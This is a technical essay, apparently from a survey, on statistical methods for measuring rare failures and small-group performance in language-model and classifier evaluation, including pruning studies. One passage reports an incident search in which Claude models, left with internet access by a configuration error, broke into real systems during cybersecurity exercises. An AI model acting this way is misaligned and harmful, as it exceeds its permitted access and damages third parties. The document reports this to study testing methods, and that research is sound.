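Tests of safety edge cases often end with no failures at all. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a feared side effect. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* takes as the upper limit the rate at which this chance has shrunk to a chosen small value. For 95% confidence the value is 5%:

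$$(1-p_{\max})^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, recommends it for samples above 30. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can exclude failure rates above about 1%. If there were only 16 trials, the developer could exclude only rates above 17%, using the exact formula.

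The rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. For a subgroup, $n$ is the number of trials in it. A chatbot with no failures in 10,000 general prompts has an overall failure rate below 0.03%, but if only 50 of the prompts came from speakers of one language, the upper limit on the failure rate for those speakers is 6%.

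Two models can both complete 300 trials without a failure even if one has a failure rate of 0.9% and the other a rate of zero. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes 2,300 trials per model, as the table shows. If 2% of ordinary traffic is relevant, a developer who samples it at random needs 115,000 prompts to collect 2,300 relevant ones.

These figures assume independent trials. But test makers often stretch a small set of prompts by rewording or translating them, and a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on the others. Miller measured the effect on existing benchmarks by treating related questions as a cluster. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, it was three times the naive one. Standard error shrinks with the square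 root of the sample size, so DROP is only as precise as a test with a ninth as many independent questions.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also tells reviewers to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm. If a detector catches only half of the failures, detecting none in $n$ trials limits the true failure rate to $6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

A 2026 search by Anthropic shows how much the count of rare failures depends on how they are detected. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems while working on an exercise. The incidents involved six test runs, about one in 23,500. At that rate, a test with 805 runs would have a 3% chance of containing at least one such run. The scan, which relied on a search by AI agents, missed a set of transcripts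 from tests where models also had internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in that set. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as severe.

The overall rate of a failure is the product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{situation})$$

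In Anthropic's case the situation was very rare. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. When Anthropic recreated one such scenario in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. A failure that appears once in tens of thousands of transcripts can therefore be the usual outcome in the situation that causes it. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not included that situation. The incidents were unrelated to training on less data, but they are a reason to test rare situations directly instead of waiting for them to appear in a general sample.

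### Worst groups and worst prompts

The simplest way to keep an average from hiding a loss in the tail is to report the lowest group score. This score, called worst-group accuracy, is the minimum of the $a_g$ in the weighted sum, so a group with 2% of the prompts counts as much as one with 60%. Someone has to define the groups and sort every test prompt into them. The measure misses poor performance in a group that nobody thought to define, or in a small part of a larger group that does well overall.

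The lowest of several noisy group scores is also, on average, lower than the true success rate of the worst group. If ten groups of 16 prompts each have a true success rate of 80%, the lowest score will average about 64% by chance alone. Worst-group scores from a small test therefore look alarming even if nothing is wrong, and a comparison between two models is fair only if both are tested on the same prompts, divided into the same groups.

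Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, doesn't need groups. It is the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell \mid \ell \ge q_\alpha\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a prompt, such as the probability that the model fails on it, and $q_\alpha$ is the loss that only a share $\alpha$ of prompts reaches. For example, two models could each fail on 10% of answers to 100 prompts. The first fails 10% of the time on every prompt. The second always fails on two prompts and fails about 8% of the time on the rest. With $\alpha$ at 2%, the conditional value at risk is 10% for the first model and 100% for the second.

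This measure is an upper bound on the average loss of any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the prompts, whether or not anyone has identified the group. It is pessimistic, because the worst 2% of prompts may have nothing in common except that they are hard or that the judge scored them wrongly. With only one pass-or-fail answer per prompt, it also can't distinguish a model that fails on 10% of prompts from one that fails on 5%, because the worst 2% are all failures for both. Researchers need graded scores, or enough answers per prompt to estimate a probability of failure.

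### Sampling the tail on purpose

A developer can test with a much larger share of tail prompts than occurs in normal use, then correct for this when computing the average. In the example from the start of this section, 300 tail prompts and 700 ordinary ones would give a precise score for each group. Multiplying the tail score by 0.02 and the ordinary score by 0.98, then adding the results, gives the average for normal use. The accuracy of this average depends on the estimate of each group's share, which usually comes from records of real conversations.

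Companies with such records can also replay them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having a new model write a replacement. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of 20 unwanted behaviors were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method keeps each kind of conversation as common as it is in real use, so rare situations seldom appear, as in any random sample. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Outside researchers can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, though in OpenAI's test the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

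Oversampling works for answers as well as prompts. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, but after 10,000 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen.

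The judge may have wrongly flagged some of those answers as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers.

Generating 10,000 answers for every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They drew answers from an altered version $q$ of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model $p$ was to produce it:

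$$\hat P(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

In this formula, $y_1,\dots,y_k$ are the sampled answers to prompt $x$, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it once in ten. Each harmful answer from the altered model is then weighted by 0.001, the ratio of the two probabilities. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. The original model would have a 95% chance of giving no harmful answers in 500 tries. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

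The method needs access to the model's weights, which academic tests of data selection have because they use open models. It gives a separate estimate for each prompt, and small changes in wording can change that estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. A test with one wording per rare situation could therefore rank a full-data model above or below a reduced-data model by chance.

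### Forecasting failures from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that have not yet appeared in testing. For each test prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behavior. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest ones can be used to estimate the tail beyond the tested prompts.

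Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts $S(\psi)$ above a high score follows a simple pattern:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad -\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{1/a}$$

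The slope $a$ is negative, and $C$ is a constant that depends on $a$ and $b$. Each time $n$ grows tenfold, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the elicitation probability is above 0.1% for one prompt in 100 and above 1% for one in 1,000. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives 3.1 for one prompt in 10,000, a probability of 4.6%, and 2.0 for one in 100,000, or 13%. A developer who saw no prompt fail more than about 1% of the time in the test can thus expect one prompt in 100,000 to fail about once in eight tries.

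Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test and checked the forecasts against larger sets of prompts. For requests for instructions on making dangerous substances, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because repeated sampling takes too much compute. The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues could make it practical to measure the probability of harmful responses more broadly.

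Accuracy to within a factor of ten is acceptable for deciding whether a danger exists, but it is too coarse to show that a model trained on a tenth of the data fails twice as often as another. The forecast also holds only if future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. If the test contains no requests in Filipino, the ten highest scores can't be used to predict failures for Filipino speakers, however well the line fits.

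Both methods require estimates of small probabilities, and a model behind a paid interface often gives the user only its text. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event from text alone by approaching the event in steps. They generate prompts, keep the fraction with the most extreme answers, generate variations on those, and repeat. If each step keeps the top 10% and three steps reach the event, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. As few as 200 answers were enough for an estimate. The events were extremely long answers and extremely repetitive ones, which are easy to score on a scale. The prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not describe ordinary use. A test of data selection can still use these probabilities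 to compare two models under identical conditions.

### A test for differing preferences

All of these methods rely on a judge to decide which answers are good, and for minority users the judge can be the problem, as in the home-loan example. The benchmark *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a user asks for.

Each of its 1,097 items starts from an ordinary prompt and has four responses in clearly different styles, which vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model rewrote the prompt so that response would be the best choice. In one item, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery goes with a terse, formal response, and a request for a talk to teenagers at a safety workshop goes with a longer, casual one. Each new prompt also has two rewordings, so each item has 12 prompts in total.

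This design detects a reward model that ranks the four responses in the same order whatever the prompt. Such a model gets exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right, because each pair appears twice, with a different response as the better one each time. It picks the best of the four responses in exactly a quarter of cases.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and scoring setups. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a model trained specifically to score responses. The best accuracy at picking the top response out of four was 49.27%, from the much larger general model Qwen3-235B. These scores are well above those of a fixed taste, but even the best model chose the wrong response out of four about half the time. Qwen3-235B was also unstable, giving the same ranking under all three wordings of a prompt in only 16% of cases, compared with 58% for the Skywork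 model.

A Tülu 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 62.7% pairwise accuracy, but the DPO version of the same model, used as an implicit reward model, reached only 55.4%. BeeS, the reward gap and Selective DPO all use implicit rewards of this kind to score training pairs for data selection. If these scores barely change with a preference stated in the prompt, they are unlikely to show that a label is correct when it reflects an unstated preference.

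RMGAP covers only part of the problem. Its prompts and responses come from language models, its preferences concern style and not religion or culture, and it is entirely in English. Its safety items contain only harmless requests, and Zhou and Li removed refusals, so the benchmark can't show whether a reward model correctly distinguishes requests that should be answered from those that should be refused. They also did not train chat models with the reward models they tested, or vary the amount of preference data used to train those reward models.

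### A fair test of reduced data

A test of whether data selection harms the tail needs four models: the starting model, one trained on the full data, one trained on the selected subset, and one trained on a random subset of the same size. The gap between the full-data model and the random-subset model measures the effect of having less data, and the gap between the two subset models measures the effect of the selection rule.

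The amount of training has to match as well. With 60,000 pairs in batches of 128, one pass over the full data takes 469 steps, and one pass over a tenth of it takes 47. A difference between the models could then come from the number of updates instead of the choice of pairs. Repeating each subset ten times is a better solution than stopping the full-data run after 47 steps, when the model has trained on only a random tenth of the pairs. Researchers should also report single-pass results, because developers may prefer a single pass in practice and repetition can cause overfitting.

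Each training run should be repeated several times with different random seeds and a new draw of the random subset, because the standard error from test prompts doesn't cover variation between runs. If tail scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, and each method has three runs, two methods must differ by about 7 points for the difference to be significant. A model's answers to the same prompt also vary. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, two tests of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Sampling several answers per prompt reduces this noise but can't replace additional prompts. In an example from Miller where prompts vary widely in difficulty, even unlimited answers per prompt remove only two thirds of the variance.

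Researchers should choose the tail groups before they see any results. Anyone who checks 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one false loss, and a researcher who wants good news can pick the groups that did well. A correction for multiple tests, which *evalci* includes, controls the risk of false losses if the number of groups is known. Researchers must also not use the test prompts to tune the selection rule. Reporting how many training pairs the rule kept for each group helps readers tell a loss of coverage from other causes.

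A statistically insignificant difference is also not enough to show that two models perform equally. If each model succeeds on 80% of 300 tail prompts and their scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends 6.4 points in each direction, so an observed difference of zero is still compatible with a loss of 6 points. Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter and claim equality only if the interval excludes losses of that size or larger.

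This experiment would be inexpensive by the standards of the field. If nine trained models and the starting model each answered five tail groups of 300 prompts, there would be 15,000 answers to judge. At Lambert's prices for preference labels, this would cost less than $150 with AI judges and at least $15,000 with human judges. AI judges are least reliable in the tail, so a sensible compromise is to have people from the affected groups check a sample of the AI verdicts.

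The studies of BeeS, the reward gap, Selective DPO and the Data Map each include parts of this design, but none tested groups chosen because they were rare.

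## What data pruning does to small groups in classifiers

Researchers have run much of this experiment on classifiers, models that assign each input one label from a fixed list. Data pruning removes training examples judged redundant, noisy or unhelpful, and a coreset is the small subset used in place of the full data. Classifiers offer the cleanest evidence because every test example has a known right answer and often a known group, so researchers can compare average accuracy with accuracy on the worst-performing group. All the evidence in this section comes from image and text classifiers, so it applies to aligned language models only by analogy.

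### Why a single example can matter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect pruning to hurt small groups. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photos labeled "bird", for example, show many species, some close up, some in foliage and some in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a dataset contains exactly one example of some of them.

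Suppose a learning algorithm can't work out the label of such a singleton from the rest of the data. If the singleton's subpopulation has a frequency of about $1/n$, learning the label pays off, because about one in $n$ future inputs will resemble it. If it is an outlier that will almost never recur, learning its label gains nothing. One example is too little to tell the two cases apart, so the algorithm does best by fitting all singletons, outliers included. Feldman puts a price on failing to do so:

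$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[\text{singletons misclassified}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance of drawing it exactly once in $n$ tries is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear once. In Feldman's example there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Each misclassified singleton, meaning the only training example from its subpopulation, adds at least $0.47/n$ to the error, about five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. Singletons make up about 17% of the training examples. With ten classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and an algorithm that guesses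 on all the singletons ends up about 7 percentage points above that.

Pruning followed by training is a learning algorithm that starts from the full data, so the bound applies to it. The bound predicts that removing near copies of common examples has little effect on accuracy, while removing singletons lowers accuracy on the rare subpopulations they came from. Random pruning can also remove small groups entirely. Keeping a random tenth of the data leaves a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of losing every example from a group of ten, but almost no chance of losing all of a group of 100.

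Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* by training 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 classes. They gave each photo a memorization score, which is the difference between how often models gave it the recorded label when they had trained on it and when they had not. Removing the roughly 32% of photos that scored 0.3 or higher lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing as many photos at random.

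One likely reason for this modest gap is that the memorized photos included both unusual but correctly labeled images, which help, and outliers or mislabeled ones, which don't. Feldman and Zhang also found more direct evidence for the theory. The classification of 1,298 test photos, 2.6% of the test set, depended significantly on exactly one training photo, and in most of the pairs they inspected, the two photos looked alike. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

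### Rare or mislabeled?

Most pruning methods for classifiers rank examples by difficulty. A widely used score is EL2N, which Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

The vector $p(x)$ holds the model's predicted probability for each class, and $y$ has a 1 for the recorded label and a 0 for every other class. The average is over several training runs, each scored after a few passes through the data. With two classes, the score is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Paul and colleagues pruned the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photos in ten classes, and test accuracy rose slightly.

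Waterbirds, a standard test of worst-group accuracy, shows the weakness of such scores. Its images are photos of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Because 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, a model can do well by looking mostly at the background. Suppose it gives a correctly labeled waterbird on land only a 10% chance of being a waterbird. The image's EL2N score is then 1.27. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" gets the same score if the model also gives that label a 10% chance. A pruning rule based on this score would therefore keep both images or drop both.

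The home-loan pair and the mislabeled arithmetic pair had the same problem, and EL2N is mathematically related to the reward gap, $\Delta r$. If we treat a preference pair as a two-class problem, the model gives the recorded winner a probability of $\sigma(\Delta r)$, so the EL2N score is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma(-\Delta r)$. With a single scoring model, ranking pairs from highest to lowest EL2N is therefore the same as ranking them from smallest to largest reward gap.

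Paul and colleagues found signs of both kinds of example at the top of the ranking. When they trained on 40% of CIFAR-10, the best subset left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, and it left out more after they randomized 10% of the labels. They still advise caution about excluding high scorers without a validation set, citing Feldman's argument, but a validation set helps only if it contains the rare cases.

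They also compared EL2N with memorization scores on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and found no correlation. Keeping the examples with high EL2N scores therefore doesn't guarantee keeping the singletons in Feldman's theory. Memorization scores can't separate useful tail examples from useless ones either. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, models probably memorize all tail examples, and the useful ones differ only in their effect on other inputs. Measuring that effect requires test examples of the same rare kind. Without them, a developer needs new information, such as a second label from someone who knows the subject.

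### Similar averages, different worst groups

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of how pruning affects small groups, covering eight image datasets and two text datasets. In each dataset, a misleading feature such as the background usually appears with a certain class, and each combination of class and feature forms a group. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of the 4,795 training images.

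Dharmasiri and colleagues scored examples in five ways. Three of the scores come from training a model on the full data: EL2N, the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and the number of times the model learns an example and then forgets it. The other two use a pretrained network to turn each example into a point and measure its distance from the nearest cluster center or from the center of its class. They then picked the subset using one of five policies: the hardest examples, the easiest, those nearest the median score, a stratified sample across the range of scores, or a random sample. As a benchmark, they added a random sample with group sizes as equal as possible, which requires group labels that developers seldom have.

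They balanced the classes in every subset and kept the number of training updates constant. The table gives their results, in percent, for subsets containing a tenth of Waterbirds. Policies that need a score use EL2N.

| Images kept | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 95.1 | 29.1 |
| Random | 95.3 | 40.5 |
| Random, balanced by group | 95.6 | 88.6 |
| Nearest the median | 95.9 | 47.2 |
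| Stratified | 96.3 | 67.4 |
| Hardest | 96.7 | 68.5 |

Average accuracy varies by at most 1.6 points, while worst-group accuracy varies by almost 60. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average, so a 60-point loss in that group lowers the average by only 0.7 points.

Using less data also lowered accuracy, even when the examples were chosen at random. When Dharmasiri and colleagues cut the random subset from 60% of Waterbirds to 10%, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.3%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 67.3% to 40.5%.

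With 40% of the data, no policy was best everywhere. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses. The score is again EL2N.

| Dataset | Random | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 (96.6) | 74.6 (98.0) | 30.2 (95.2) |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 73.8 (88.3) | 78.5 (90.6) | 58.6 (86.4) |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 77.4 (88.8) | 63.0 (84.3) | 43.2 (68.1) |
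| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 60.5 (78.8) | 46.0 (61.5) | 46.0 (78.1) |
| CelebA hair (blond or not) | 58.9 (93.4) | 38.3 (94.9) | 79.0 (88.0) |

Training on the hardest examples gave better worst-group accuracy than training on a random subset in six of the ten datasets, worse in three and the same in one. Training on the easiest examples did worse than random in nine. On Waterbirds, it did worse because it left out about 150 of the hardest waterbirds, which could include all 56 waterbirds on land. An even split between the classes has room for only about 960 of the roughly 1,110 waterbirds.

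The exception is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which blond men are the smallest group. Keeping the hardest photos gives a higher average than a random subset but lowers the worst group's accuracy by 20 points. The class balancing suggests how pruning can hurt a small group without removing any of its examples. Only about 15% of the photos show blond hair, so every 40% subset keeps all of them, including every blond man, and the policy decides only which of the other photos remain. The hardest of these presumably look nearly blond, so a model trained on them learns to call borderline cases "not blond". A model trained on the easiest ones calls more people blond, which helps blond men but lowers the average by 5 points.

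The MultiNLI result is the closest parallel to a claim that a data-efficient method matches average scores on a language task. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the misleading feature is a negation such as "never". Training on the easiest 40% of the pairs gave average accuracy within a point of training on the random subset, but worst-group accuracy was 14 points lower. In CivilComments, where the misleading feature is a mention of a gender, race, religion or similar identity, training on either the hardest or the easiest comments gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than training on random ones.

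Small differences in these results are unreliable, because Dharmasiri and colleagues report one figure per setting without a margin of error, and some of the test groups are tiny. Random variation probably doesn't explain gaps of 20 points or more that recur at several subset sizes, such as those between the hardest and easiest Waterbirds images.

The choice of score also affects how unbalanced a subset is. Dharmasiri and colleagues measure imbalance by dividing the share of a class that has a feature by the share of all examples that have it, then taking the highest ratio. In a tenth of UrbanCars-C, a dataset of city and country cars, the ratio was 1.54 for the hardest examples by EL2N, 2.0 for the easiest and 1.92 for a random subset. When the score was distance from the nearest cluster center, the ratio stayed between 1.92 and 1.93 for the four policies that use scores. Distance scores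 are therefore less likely to remove a group by accident. The choice of policy still affects accuracy with these scores, since worst-group accuracy on a tenth of Waterbirds ranged from 23.9% to 55.9% depending on the policy.

### When very little data remains

Keeping the hardest examples stops working when the subset is very small. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured average accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing 30% to 90% of the training images. The model trained on all the images reached 95.2%.

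| Images kept | 30% removed | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Hardest by EL2N | 95.4 | 94.6 | 87.5 | 70.3 | 22.3 |
| Most often forgotten | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 95.4 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the model trained on the hardest tenth learned little. On ImageNet, training on the hardest tenth by EL2N gave 13.0% accuracy, against 52.3% for a random tenth. These figures are averages, and the models lost accuracy mostly on common cases. Easy examples tend to lie in the densest regions of the data, so removing them first eventually empties those regions.

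Zheng and colleagues describe this as a loss of coverage, meaning how well a subset represents all the regions of the data. They measure it as the average distance from a test example to the nearest example in the subset:

$$\text{AUC}_{pr}(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{x' \in S} d(x', x)\Big]$$

With 90% of the images removed, this distance was 0.589 for a random subset and 0.631 for the most often forgotten images. The paper's method, CCS, first discards a share of the hardest examples, then divides the rest into 50 ranges of difficulty and draws the same number from each where possible. Its distance was 0.592, almost the same as for the random subset, although its accuracy was nearly seven points higher. Coverage in this sense helps explain why selecting the hardest examples fails, but not why CCS beats random selection.

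CCS may be a poor choice for the tail. When removing 90% of CIFAR-10, it first discards the hardest 30% of the images because mislabeled examples collect there, but rare examples do too. This step helps average accuracy, which was only 59.4% when stratified sampling was used without it. Zheng and colleagues did not report accuracy by class, but Hassan, Khare and Paik (2026) later did in *RCAP*. They trained a small classifier on top of a pretrained image network, using half of ImageNet. When CCS chose that half, average accuracy was 74.8% and accuracy on the worst class was zero, compared with 84.5% and 20.7% when they used all the data.

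Balancing the groups does not prevent this collapse. Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets with equal numbers from each group and varied only which examples they took within a group. In very small subsets of Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, the hardest examples gave lower worst-group accuracy than random or easy ones. Suppose that 12 of the 56 waterbirds on land are mislabeled or unrecognizable. A balanced subset of 96 images would include 24 from this group. A random 24 would include about five of the bad images, but the hardest 24 might include all 12, which would be half of the group's training images.

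On the text dataset CivilComments, a model trained on the hardest tenth of the examples had an average accuracy of 10%, compared with 85% for a model trained on a random tenth. Guessing at random between "toxic" and "neutral" would be right half the time, so the first model had learned something close to the opposite of the correct rule. This would be expected if many of the hardest comments were mislabeled, or looked toxic without being so.

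Discarding the hardest 3% of examples before selection improved worst-group accuracy in several of the smallest subsets. Dharmasiri and colleagues advise developers without group labels to prefer difficult examples and to make the subset large enough that training on it gives at least the same average accuracy as training on a random subset. This advice is reasonable for most of their datasets but fails on CelebA, where training on the hardest 40% of photos met the average-accuracy condition but still gave much lower worst-group accuracy.

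### Pruning that helps the worst class

In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) set out to prune data without sacrificing hard classes. They had found that Dynamic Uncertainty, which keeps the examples whose predictions vary most during training, had arguably the best average accuracy with one network on CIFAR-100, but had removed some classes entirely by the time it cut the dataset to a tenth of its size.

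Their remedy is to give each class a quota based on its error rate and then choose at random within the class. A model trained on the full data supplies the accuracy $r_k$ for each class $k$ on held-out examples. If the developer wants to keep a share $d$ of the $N$ examples, and class $k$ has $N_k$ of them, the share to keep from that class is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k (1-r_k)\,\frac{N_k}{N}$$

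For example, take three classes with 1,000 examples each and accuracies of 95%, 80% and 50%. The average error rate $Z$ is 0.25. To keep half of the data, DRoP takes 10% of the first class, 40% of the second and all of the third, or 1,500 examples in total. When the formula gives a number larger than the class, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the excess among the others by the same rule.

Vysogorets and colleagues justify the quotas with a simple model. Two equally common classes follow bell curves centered at −1 and 1, and the second is twice as wide. The cutoff with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. A slightly different cutoff misclassifies 9.1% of each. Ordinary training produces the second cutoff if the data contain twice as many examples of the wide class. This lowers the wide class's error by 3 percentage points and raises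 the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

The results on CIFAR-100 have the same pattern. With half of the data, DRoP raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4%, well above the full-data result. Average accuracy fell by just under 6 points, so a developer who selected methods by average accuracy would have rejected DRoP. Training on all the data with classes reweighted by their error rates raised worst-class accuracy by 5.7 points. Pruning can improve worst-class accuracy because ordinary training minimizes average error, and removing easy examples shifts the balance toward the hard classes.

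Later tests by Hassan and colleagues were less favorable to DRoP. With a different network on CIFAR-100, training on half of the data, chosen with DRoP's quotas, gave a worst-class accuracy of 54%, against 55% for the full data. Training on a tenth gave 11%. On half of ImageNet, DRoP's worst-class accuracy was zero. It did much better on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photos in 13 classes of 381 to 196,613 images each. With a tenth of the photos, its worst-class accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 69.7% for the full data. Drawing a new random tenth for each pass gave 0.7%. That method removes no photo permanently, so part of the loss may come from having fewer training updates. Quotas seem to work best when there are few classes and their sizes differ greatly.

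Hassan and colleagues' method, RCAP, recalculates the quotas after every pass and favors examples with a high loss. It also caps each loss so examples with wrong labels are less likely to dominate. Using a tenth of the data in each pass, it reached a worst-class accuracy of 26.0% on ImageNet, compared with 20.7% for full training, and its average accuracy was within a point of full training's. It also beat full training on the worst class in CelebA and Waterbirds, by about a point each. RCAP reduces computing time, but every example still needs a label because the method can return to any of them later.

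### From classifiers to language models

If preference data behave like these datasets, rules for selecting preference pairs carry different risks. BeeS and Selective DPO favor pairs with clear winners, much like the easy policy, which lowered worst-group accuracy in nine of ten datasets. The reward-gap rule corresponds to the hard policy, which more often helps small groups but can collapse when little data remains. Such a collapse could explain Deng and colleagues' poor result with the most negative implicit margins, though Qi and colleagues saw none with a similar rule. Neither team measured worst-group performance, so the predicted effects on small groups still need to be tested.

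Classifier results may not carry over directly to preference data, partly because classifiers have fixed labels. An annotator who labels a photo of a waterbird "landbird" has made a mistake, but two people can disagree about the better answer to a mortgage question without either being wrong. The confusion of rare examples with mislabeled ones is therefore probably worse in preference data, because a filter can treat a whole group's consistent preference as noise.

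DRoP also needs a list of classes and the accuracy for each, but no such list exists for everything people ask a chatbot. Developers could set quotas by task or language, using tags like those of Djuhera and colleagues. These quotas would protect only the categories someone thought to name, provided each has enough held-out examples to measure its error rate reliably.

Pretraining is the best reason to expect smaller losses in language models. The CIFAR networks started from random parameters and learned everything from the images that remained. Dharmasiri and colleagues used pretrained networks and still found large losses in small groups, but those networks had learned far less than a current language model has before alignment begins. Pretraining matters under Feldman's bound because the bound counts only the singletons an algorithm gets wrong. If a language model can already translate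 Japanese into Filipino, deleting the one training pair on that task may not hurt its performance. Pretraining is less likely to supply a rule that the developer made up, such as exactly which questions about household chemicals the model should refuse.

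## Rare requests and the coverage of instruction-tuning data

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Researchers have tested many ways of selecting this data on language models, so the evidence is more direct than that from classifiers. But most of the tests measure broad skills such as math and coding, and very few cover rare requests.

### How a type of request vanishes

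Suppose a dataset contains $m$ examples of some type of request, and a developer keeps a random share $k$ of the data. The chance that no example of the type survives is

$$P(\text{none survive}) = (1-k)^m$$

If the full dataset has ten examples of a rare request, a random tenth of the data has a $0.9^{10}$ chance of including none of them, which is about 35%, the same as for classifiers. The table gives the chance for other cases.

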